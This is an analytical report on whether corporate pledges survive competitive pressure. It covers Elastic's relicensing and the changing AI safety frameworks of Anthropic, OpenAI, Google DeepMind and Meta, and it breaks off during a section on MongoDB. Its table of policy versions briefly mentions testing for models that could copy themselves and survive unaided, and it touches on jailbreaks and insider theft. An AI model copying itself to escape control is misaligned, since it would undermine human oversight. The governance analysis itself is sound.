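# How durable are corporate openness and safety pledges under competitive pressure

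## What a corporate pledge is and why competition strains it

A corporate pledge is a public promise about future conduct that a company makes without being legally required to. In April 2018 Elastic, which develops the search program Elasticsearch, wrote that it had not changed the open-source licence on its existing code "and we never will". In January 2021 it announced more restrictive licences for new versions of Elasticsearch and its companion program Kibana, and added "circumstances have changed" as a footnote to the old promise. Both quotations appear in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, a post by AWS, Amazon's cloud business and the rival Elastic blamed for the change. AWS had an interest in publicising them, but a reader's comment on the website of Dirk Riehle, who writes about the software industry, also quotes the "never" sentence and gives the address of Elastic's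 own page.

By the second date, the company stood to lose much more by keeping its promise. A market shock is a change that sharply increases what a company stands to lose by keeping a pledge, and a pledge is durable if it still constrains what the company does after such a shock. Years of keeping a pledge when doing so is easy are weak evidence that it is durable.

### Three families of pledge

Openness pledges concern who may use a company's work, and on what terms. An open-source licence lets anyone read, run, change and pass on a program for any purpose, including selling it in competition with the company that wrote it. In a 2018 notice about Elastic's plans, posted on the company's forum, Falk explained that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, keeps a strict definition of open source, and that code people can only inspect does not meet it. A licence that lets people read the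 code but restricts some uses is called source-available.

An open-source licence protects users of the versions already released, because the company cannot take back the rights it granted, but the licence does not cover future versions. An openness pledge is a promise about those versions. For example, Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open* (2018) assured users that the company would remain an open source company.

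Public-purpose pledges concern what a company is for, and some founders back them with a legal structure. One is a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that owns or controls the business. Its board must serve a stated mission and can in principle overrule the business when profit and mission conflict. Another is the public benefit corporation, which is an ordinary for-profit company in most respects, but its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Founders choose either structure freely, but their choice creates some legal duties, which makes public-purpose pledges a little different from a promise in a blog post.

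In a safety pledge, a company says what it will refrain from doing or will check first. AI companies make these pledges mainly through safety frameworks, which are a developer's published rules for testing its advanced models and responding if they reach dangerous capabilities. Companies have also made safety pledges to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight commitments that 15 companies made in 2023, seven companies in July and the rest in September. The companies promised to make sure products were safe before release, secure their models and earn public trust, and said they intended to do so until regulation covering the same issues took effect. In September 2026, six companies signed a newer accord on audits and internal controls, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, also describe as voluntary.

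### The commitment problem

Corporate pledges create what economists call a commitment problem. A company benefits from a pledge early, when programmers adopt its software and contribute code, researchers take jobs there, and legislators hold off on regulation. Keeping the pledge may require sacrifices later, but by then the company already has the users and staff and can reconsider the pledge.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) describes the problem of trust as a game between two players. The first, say a user, decides whether to rely on the second, say a company. If the user stays away, both get a modest payoff. If she relies on the company and it honours her trust, both do better. But the company does better still by abusing her trust, which leaves her worse off than if she had stayed away. A company that cares only about its payoff will abuse the trust, and a user who understands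 this will not rely on it. Both then get only the modest payoff, so the problem also hurts a company that would like to be believed.

One remedy is to set a penalty for breach in advance. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but insists he will pay only $16,000. His insistence alone proves nothing, but suppose he has made an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. Schelling also noticed that the seller can offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer. Corporate pledges have the same weakness whenever those with the power to enforce them, such as a board or a lead investor, have their own reasons to release the company.

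A promise is harder to escape when a court can enforce it. Corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow, because few lenders would lend to a company they couldn't sue. In Schelling's words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A promise in a blog post or policy document usually gives its readers much weaker grounds to sue than a loan gives a bank.

That leaves reputation, which Schelling argued works only when other people can learn both what the promiser said and what the promiser then did. A country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible" has risked very little, because nobody can measure compliance. It may be better to promise something observable, even if it is not quite the thing that matters. Schelling also remarked that any visible loophole makes a threat less credible, and the same is true of promises. He suggested cutting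 a large promise into small ones. If two parties each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays, both will be tempted to cheat, but if they alternate small payments, only one instalment is at risk at a time. A pledge with yearly milestones gives outsiders similar protection, because they find out early if the company is not keeping it.

In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Williamson (1983) used "hostages" to mean what the parties to an exchange put at risk to support it, and linked credible commitments to specialised investments that are hard to reverse. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job. No contract obliges him to stay, but leaving would now mean moving again. In Raub's simple model, a hostage binds the promiser if it is worth more to them than what they would gain by abusing trust.

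For corporate pledges, it matters who has invested. If a customer has made a costly, specialised investment by rebuilding its systems around one supplier's program, and the supplier has made none in return, the supplier holds the hostage. Hostages are also signals. Raub points out that an employee may buy the house because he expects no outside offers anyway. Similarly, a company that expects little temptation to break a pledge gives up little by binding itself, so when a tightly drawn pledge survives, the binding may be only part of the reason.

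How much can reputation do with no court behind it? Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that buyers tell one another everything at once, so that a firm which cheats a single customer loses all its future sales at the higher price. Even this, they showed, is not enough. The firm must also be earning profits that it would lose. If an honest firm earns *h* each period, a cheating firm earns *c* once, and the interest rate is *r*, the firm stays honest only while

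*c* / *h* < (1 + *r*) / *r*

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 21, so a firm will pass up a one-time gain of up to 21 periods' honest profit. A firm short of cash values the future less, and at a rate of 50 percent the limit falls to 3 periods' profit. Where competition has driven the price down to cost, honest profit *h* is zero, so the firm always cheats on any quality that buyers cannot check before they pay.

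Competition strains pledges mainly because a strong rival makes breaking them more tempting and reduces the future profits that made honesty worthwhile. In the model, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Some founders plainly do, though they may not be in charge when the shock comes.

### A condition for keeping a pledge

Put together, these arguments give a rough test. A company keeps its pledge while

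*gain from breaking it* < *expected legal penalties* + *lost users* + *lost staff* + *lost trust*

The expected legal penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Lost trust covers losses not already counted under users and staff: future customers who put less faith in the company's next promise, partners who ask for that promise in writing, and officials who stop taking the company at its word.

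Larkfield is an imaginary database company that has promised to keep its program open source. All the figures below are invented. The first two columns show the promise before and after a large cloud provider starts selling Larkfield's program as its own service. The last column shows a better-designed promise under competition from the same provider.

| Invented figures, $ million | Before the rival | After the rival | After the rival, stronger pledge |
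|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the pledge | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected legal penalties | 2 (10% chance of 20) | 2 (10% chance of 20) | 16 (40% chance of 40) |
| Lost users | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| Lost staff | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lost trust | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Total cost of breaking | 22 | 18 | 45 |
| Result | Keeps it | Breaks it | Keeps it |

Before the rival arrives, Larkfield would lose 12 by restricting its licence. Afterwards, a restriction would win back sales from the cloud provider, and the gain rises to 40. The cost of breaking the pledge also falls, from 22 to 18, because some of the users who would have left in anger have already gone to the rival. Breaking the pledge can therefore become profitable even if Larkfield's managers are as honest as before.

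In the last column, Larkfield has written the promise into its customer contracts, which raises both the chance and the size of a legal penalty. It has made its data formats easy to move, so more users can leave. It has also promised staff that they may speak publicly about a breach, and worded the pledge plainly enough that any breach would be obvious. The total comes to 45, which is 5 more than the gain from breaking the pledge, so the pledge holds. It would have failed if the gain had been 50. Better design lets a pledge survive larger shocks, but not all of them.

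A pledge's design can also reduce the gain from breaking it. Suppose outside programmers own much of Larkfield's code and license it on the condition that anyone who passes it on keeps the same terms. Larkfield then cannot restrict new versions containing that code without the programmers' agreement, and most of the 40 disappears. The wording of a pledge cannot change the strength of the rival or the size of the market.

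The losses in the test are real but hard to measure. After Elastic's announcement, InfoQ (2021) quoted the cloud economist Corey Quinn, who called anyone still relying on the company's assurances a fool. That is lost trust, but nobody can say how many contracts Elastic lost because of it. The test also leaves out one large loss. If a company releases a dangerous AI system, most of the harm falls on people who are neither its users nor its staff, and the company takes that harm into account only as far as courts, regulators or public anger force it to. This puts safety pledges at a disadvantage that openness pledges mostly do not have, since relicensing largely hurts the company's own users and contributors.

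### Market shocks

The most common shock is a strong new rival. Elastic said it changed its license because AWS was selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch. AI companies face similar pressure from one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition acknowledging that no developer could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". A rival also gives a company a reason to break a safety pledge, since managers can tell themselves that keeping it protects nobody if someone else will build the dangerous system anyway.

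A need for money makes a company value this year's income more relative to later income, as in the 50 percent case above, and brings in investors who never made the promise. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list profit motives among the obstacles to slowing AI development and note that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings. OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, so a need for money does not by itself determine whether a company keeps its pledge.

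A takeover changes who decides whether to keep the pledge. The new owner may have its own reputation to protect, but it built that reputation with different customers. If the buyer plans to fold the product into its own range, the acquired company's good name may be worth little to it, so the lost-trust term can shrink immediately without any change in the market.

A large customer can also press a company to set its pledge aside. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, saying that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Refusing a customer does a company more harm when a competitor is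 ready to take the contract. A refusal can also attract users. Anthropic's app climbed to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute, though a few days of downloads do not show whether the company made up for losing a government customer.

### How a pledge can end

This report compares pledges using six outcomes instead of just "kept" and "broken", because many companies rewrite a promise before they act against it or let its deadline pass without comment.

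| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept under strain | A market shock made the pledge costly, and the company went on doing what it had promised. |
| Amended with notice | The company announced weaker terms before it acted on them, and the original pledge had left room for revision. |
| Lapsed unfulfilled | The promised date or occasion passed, and the company neither delivered nor openly withdrew the promise. |
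| Broken | The company acted against the terms in force, weakened them without telling anyone, or withdrew a promise it had called permanent. |
| Restored after a breach | The company broke the pledge and later resumed the conduct it had promised. |
| Untested | No market shock has yet made the pledge costly. |

Whether a change to a pledge is an amendment or a breach depends on what the company first said. Anthropic announced that it was narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and its safety framework had always been open to revision, so that pledge counts as amended with notice. Elastic also gave notice, but it had said "never", so its pledge counts as broken. An amendment may still remove as much protection as a breach would. Notice gives outsiders a chance to object or leave before the company acts, so silent changes count as breaches. Here & Now's *Left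 to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on an outside review which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

One company can also receive different codes for different promises. Three years after changing its licence, Elastic added a recognised open-source licence to the options for its source code, so it was again keeping its promise to remain an open source company. Its promise never to change the original licence was still broken, because the added licence was a different one.

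## Reading the wording: escape clauses in AI safety frameworks

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, gave up the central promise of its safety policy, following an amendment procedure it had published in advance. Anyone who read the policy closely could have seen years earlier that this was possible. AI developers' safety frameworks need careful reading because they are long and the most important condition may be in a footnote or an appendix.

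### What to look for in a pledge

The strength of a pledge depends on what the company promises to do, what event triggers that duty, who decides whether the event has happened, who can change the text, and which exceptions release the company from it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. The promise is strong because it covers training as well as release, and an unreleased model can still do damage if someone steals it. The trigger is weaker because Anthropic's own executives judged both whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how much risk was acceptable.

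A pledge's verbs also affect whether anyone can check it. Under the latest version of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, the company "will publish" a report on its models' risks every three to six months, "will work toward" regular outside review of those reports, and "would strongly consider" pausing development to make its models safer. Outsiders can check whether the reports appear on schedule, but nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to "strongly consider" a pause.

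A company that can rewrite its pledge alone can escape any commitment in it, provided it is willing to do so publicly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, but the board does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it.

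### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Most early models needed ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need ASL-3.

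Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

In the 2023 text, though, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. The terms of the pause were therefore clear only at the levels where the company was most likely to be able to implement the required safeguards.

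Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had exceptions from the start. Version 1.0 allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in version 2.0, of October 2024, went much further. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the reasoning that this would add little to the existing risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This competitor clause was in force 16 months before version 3.0.

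Successive versions of the policy strengthened some commitments and weakened others. The table draws on the policy's changelog and Anthropic's (2026) updates page.

| Version | In force from | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | (first version) |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Full tests at intervals of up to six months, not three; signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided lead to more testing, not automatically to ASL-3 |
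| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Published roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases | General commitment to pause ends |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research | |
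| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, not only far worse | The model must be able to stand in for scarce specialists, not just help a team |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with regular clearance |

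Some of the loosening came just as a rule began to apply. Anthropic excused itself from defending against sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model) than through theft. That may well be right, but anyone who had relied on the earlier wording learned of the exception when meeting the requirement was about to take effort.

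### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the safety measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately lists more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is greatest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published findings. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that even a company's chief executive could not bypass its internal controls. The old promise included measures that strong. The promise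 changed much less for less advanced chemical and biological risks, for which Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or use better ones.

The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Some are easy to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a target date of 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who discover them. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Setting separate goals like this resembles Schelling's advice to divide a large promise into small ones. The weakness is that Anthropic chooses the goals and can change them. It has said only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it cannot reach it.

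In its risk reports, Anthropic must assess the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the Trust if their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning about those rivals. The approval requirement is a real check on the excuse that rivals are worse, but it still allows the company to go ahead.

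Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete text and may publish criticism.

The last replacement is an appendix on competitors. A competitor clause normally relaxes a strict promise when rivals are careless. Anthropic's version reverses this, imposing a duty to delay only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that nobody else is close. The second is when there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the catastrophic risks. In that case, Anthropic must match their safety or wait until it can.

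Suppose instead that two rivals are close behind Anthropic and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it lacks a clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. This is when competition puts the most strain on a safety pledge. The appendix also changes the effect of uncertainty. Under the old rules, Anthropic says it applied the safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Now, if it cannot tell how advanced or how careful its rivals are, the duty to delay does not arise. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances, which it could already do.

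### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The new wording was soon tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's amended prospectus, that the company told prospective investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, the doubling plausibly owes a lot to automation, and it seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In version 3.4 Anthropic specified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's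 help.

Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about a trend.

The duty to seek outside review applies to reports on "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models it concludes have crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether the duty applies if a trend has crossed the threshold but no particular model has. The appendix on competitors is easier to apply because it also covers a model the company "will imminently develop". The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes such judgement calls.

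In practice, Anthropic had already gone beyond the minimum by giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a private version of its August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private report, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

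Version 2.2 had a comparable threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and required safeguards at that point. If that version had still been in force in November 2026, Anthropic would have had to have those safeguards in place, invoke its footnote about rivals, or stop. Under version 3.4, it has a list of safety work to carry out and report on while development continues. The definitions differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much protection the amendment removed.

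### OpenAI's competitor clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet that standard.

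A competitor clause in the same version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on an anonymous blog, summarizes the clause as letting the company lower the bar if a rival ships first. That is a fair warning, but the conditions make the clause narrower than the summary suggests.

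Its best feature is that OpenAI must tell the public when it uses the clause. Outsiders can also observe a rival's release, whereas Anthropic's appendix depends on how close its rivals are to a model they may not have announced. But OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the conditions. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also weak if the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could keep it by having only slightly more.

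In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the framework to Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and describes tighter security and closer monitoring of the company's models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and required stronger safeguards.

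This is evidence in the framework's favour, because OpenAI published a commercially awkward finding and accepted a substantial disadvantage as a result. But Constantin also reports that the company was rewriting the framework that August, just as a model approached its highest threshold. OpenAI promises to halt until the right safeguards have been specified, but it also writes the specification, so it decides how strict the promise is.

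OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. It depends on staff who can tell it that a model is dangerous. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, no outsider had a say in how the company organised the work, because a framework that names a decision-maker rarely guarantees the experts who inform the decision.

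### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels", and when tests suggest that a model is approaching one, internal councils review a plan for dealing with the risk. In the February 2025 version, the company described some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, saying they would do society little good unless all relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

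Google DeepMind's escape clause is broader than OpenAI's. The company only has to observe that the industry has not adopted similar measures, which is usually true. It does not need to identify a particular rival, confirm a release or announce that it is relying on the clause. Google DeepMind also separated its own plans from its recommendations for everyone a year before Anthropic did so in version 3.0.

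Meta's Frontier AI Framework, of February 2025, has the most direct language about stopping. Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk level if it cannot reduce the risk, and not to release a model that reaches only the high level. But a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, such as the spread of a biological weapon. If a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, so the commitment to stop does not apply and Meta does not need to amend it or announce a change. A reader who searched the document for the word "competitor" could miss this escape clause.

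The table sets the main terms side by side, with Anthropic's earlier policy for comparison.

| Framework | Trigger | Decider | Amendment rule | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Model crosses a capability threshold and the required safeguards are missing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board approves after consulting the Trust | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
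| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | For a delay: highly capable model, plus a clear lead or proof that all close rivals are safe | Same two officers; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major part | Same; publication by the day the change takes effect | No duty to delay while a close rival is careless, or while the evidence about rivals is unclear |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Model reaches High or Critical capability | Leadership, with internal advice and board oversight | Leadership approves after internal review | OpenAI may lower safeguards, with public notice, if a rival releases a comparable system without them |
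| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Model approaches a critical capability level | Internal councils | Company revises the text and publishes substantial changes | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Meta (February 2025) | Model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | Senior leaders | Company updates the text | A danger that other models already create is not unique |

All of these companies' frameworks let them take rivals' behaviour into account, and each company can change its terms without an outsider's agreement. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such frameworks, which makes it harder to abandon one quietly, but companies still largely choose their own thresholds.

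### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If that company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also argues that the old thresholds proved ambiguous, that governments acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company alone may be unable to achieve the safeguards needed at higher levels.

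Critics answer that people at Anthropic had led them to expect something firmer. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. A personal post by an Anthropic insider, *responsible scaling policy v3*, partly concedes the point, acknowledging that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. But it maintains that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

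The argument against pausing alone assumes that rivals are close enough to take the lead and less careful than the company that stops. Both assumptions are plausible, but the company judging them has a commercial interest in the answer, and every other developer can reason the same way about its own rivals. If they all do, nobody pauses, including companies that would have preferred to. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and its earlier footnote about rivals already gave it a way to respond if it did. The argument is therefore a good reason to have a competitor clause, but a weaker reason to end the general commitment before anyone had needed the clause.

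On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. So a leading developer could announce a short delay on its own without alarming investors. The old pledge had no time limit, however, and an indefinite halt to training is much more expensive than six weeks without a release. Investors may also have approved of the delay because they expected it to be short.

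Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants a slower pace and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The statement sounds sincere, but the trigger for stopping is Anthropic's own belief, which no one else could check.

The complaint about ambiguous thresholds is better supported. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, the company reported that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was becoming "increasingly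 difficult". METR's estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 shows that the problem persisted under the new policy.

But an unclear trigger is a reason to define it better, or to act cautiously when in doubt, not to drop the duty to stop even when everyone agrees that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic's point about feasibility comes closer to justifying that. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security able to withstand the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that cannot build the safeguards alone could have to stop indefinitely if it promised to wait for them. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining the higher levels so leniently that it was sure to meet them, but it says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Openly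 withdrawing a promise is better than keeping it in name only. Still, the 2023 pledge was meant for cases where safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic recognised even then that it might not be able to meet the highest levels alone.

Version 3.0 did not break Anthropic's promise as written. The company had reserved the right to amend, followed its own procedure, published its reasons and kept the old versions online for comparison, so the code "amended with notice" stands. If an executive told a recruit or an official that the company could not back out, that was a separate promise, and it may have been broken. A blog title and an insider's admission about a general impression are not enough to settle whether that happened.

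The correction was honest in that Anthropic said plainly what it was giving up and why, but the timing makes it less reassuring. The company acted "before we reach these higher levels", which avoided a breach but also meant that the original pause commitment never constrained the company at the levels where it was most needed. Meanwhile, Anthropic had benefited from being known for the commitment. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. A recruit who joined because of the pause commitment would already have given the company years of work by the time the policy changed.

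The policy was always amendable, as its defenders say, so from 2023 onwards the pledge was only as strong as the board's willingness to keep it. That should worry anyone relying on a similar text. Anthropic could have made a retreat harder by requiring the Trust's consent to any weakening, or a ninety-day wait between publishing weaker terms and using them, so that employees and customers had time to object. Since version 3.2 the Trust has had to approve the choice of outside reviewers, but under the policy it still has no vote on amendments.

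## Who can change the terms alone: the relicensing of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy because its board had the power to approve amendments. A company that promises to keep its software open can usually change course because it holds the copyright. Between 2018 and 2024, four well-known companies used that power to move their main programs from open-source to source-available licences. MongoDB and Redis make databases, Elastic makes search software, and HashiCorp makes tools for running computer systems in the cloud, most notably Terraform.

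### How a company relicenses a program

Whoever writes code, or their employer, normally owns the copyright in it. An open-source licence is a permission from that owner, and the owner can attach different terms to the next version. When Redis (2024) changed its licence, it told users they could keep using the older versions on the old terms indefinitely.

Old versions lose value over time, however, because software needs security fixes. MongoDB (2018) applied its new licence to everything it released after the day of the announcement, including fixes for earlier versions. Redis, by contrast, said it would keep supplying critical security fixes on the old terms until it released version 9.0.

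A company that wrote every line of a program can relicense it without asking anyone. But most open projects also contain code from outsiders, and the company needs the right to relicense that code too.

A company can obtain the right to relicense outsiders' code through a contributor licence agreement, which they sign before the company accepts their work. Under HashiCorp's *Contributor License Agreement*, programmers keep ownership of their code but give the company a perpetual, irrevocable right to "sublicense, and distribute" it. Sublicensing means passing the code on to others under terms the company chooses. Suppose a programmer signs the agreement and repairs a fault in Terraform in 2020. HashiCorp publishes the repair under an open licence, then in 2023 includes it in a version with tighter restrictions. She can still use her code elsewhere, but she has no say in what HashiCorp does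 with it. Edge (2023) notes in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* that such wording is typical of these agreements.

Sometimes the company does not need an agreement. Permissive licences, such as the BSD and Apache licences, require little more than keeping the copyright notices when reusing the code, so a company can build contributions under these licences into a program with stricter terms. Copyleft licences prevent this by requiring anyone who distributes the program, changed or not, to keep the same licence.

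A program is therefore hard to relicense if it has many copyright owners who have all contributed under a copyleft licence. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is an example. Its documentation's *Introduction* reports that over 1000 developers from more than 100 companies contribute in a typical three-month development cycle. They contribute under a copyleft licence, and no agreement gives any organisation wider rights. Edge considers it effectively impossible to change the kernel's licence because tens of thousands of contributors own the copyright. He adds that this could become a problem if there were ever a good reason to change the licence.

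### MongoDB, October 2018

MongoDB had promised less than the other three. BMC's *MongoDB License* reproduces an old policy in which the company said its licence was meant to bring improvements back to the community. In the same policy, MongoDB promised customers that applications that merely used the database would count as separate works. That protected customers' own programs but did not commit MongoDB to any licence for future versions.

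The database was then under the AGPL, a copyleft licence designed for software that people use over the internet. Ordinary copyleft applies when someone passes on a copy of a program, so it doesn't cover a cloud provider that only sells access to one. Under the AGPL, anyone who modifies the program and lets others use it over a network must publish the modified code, but a provider that runs the program unchanged doesn't have to publish anything.

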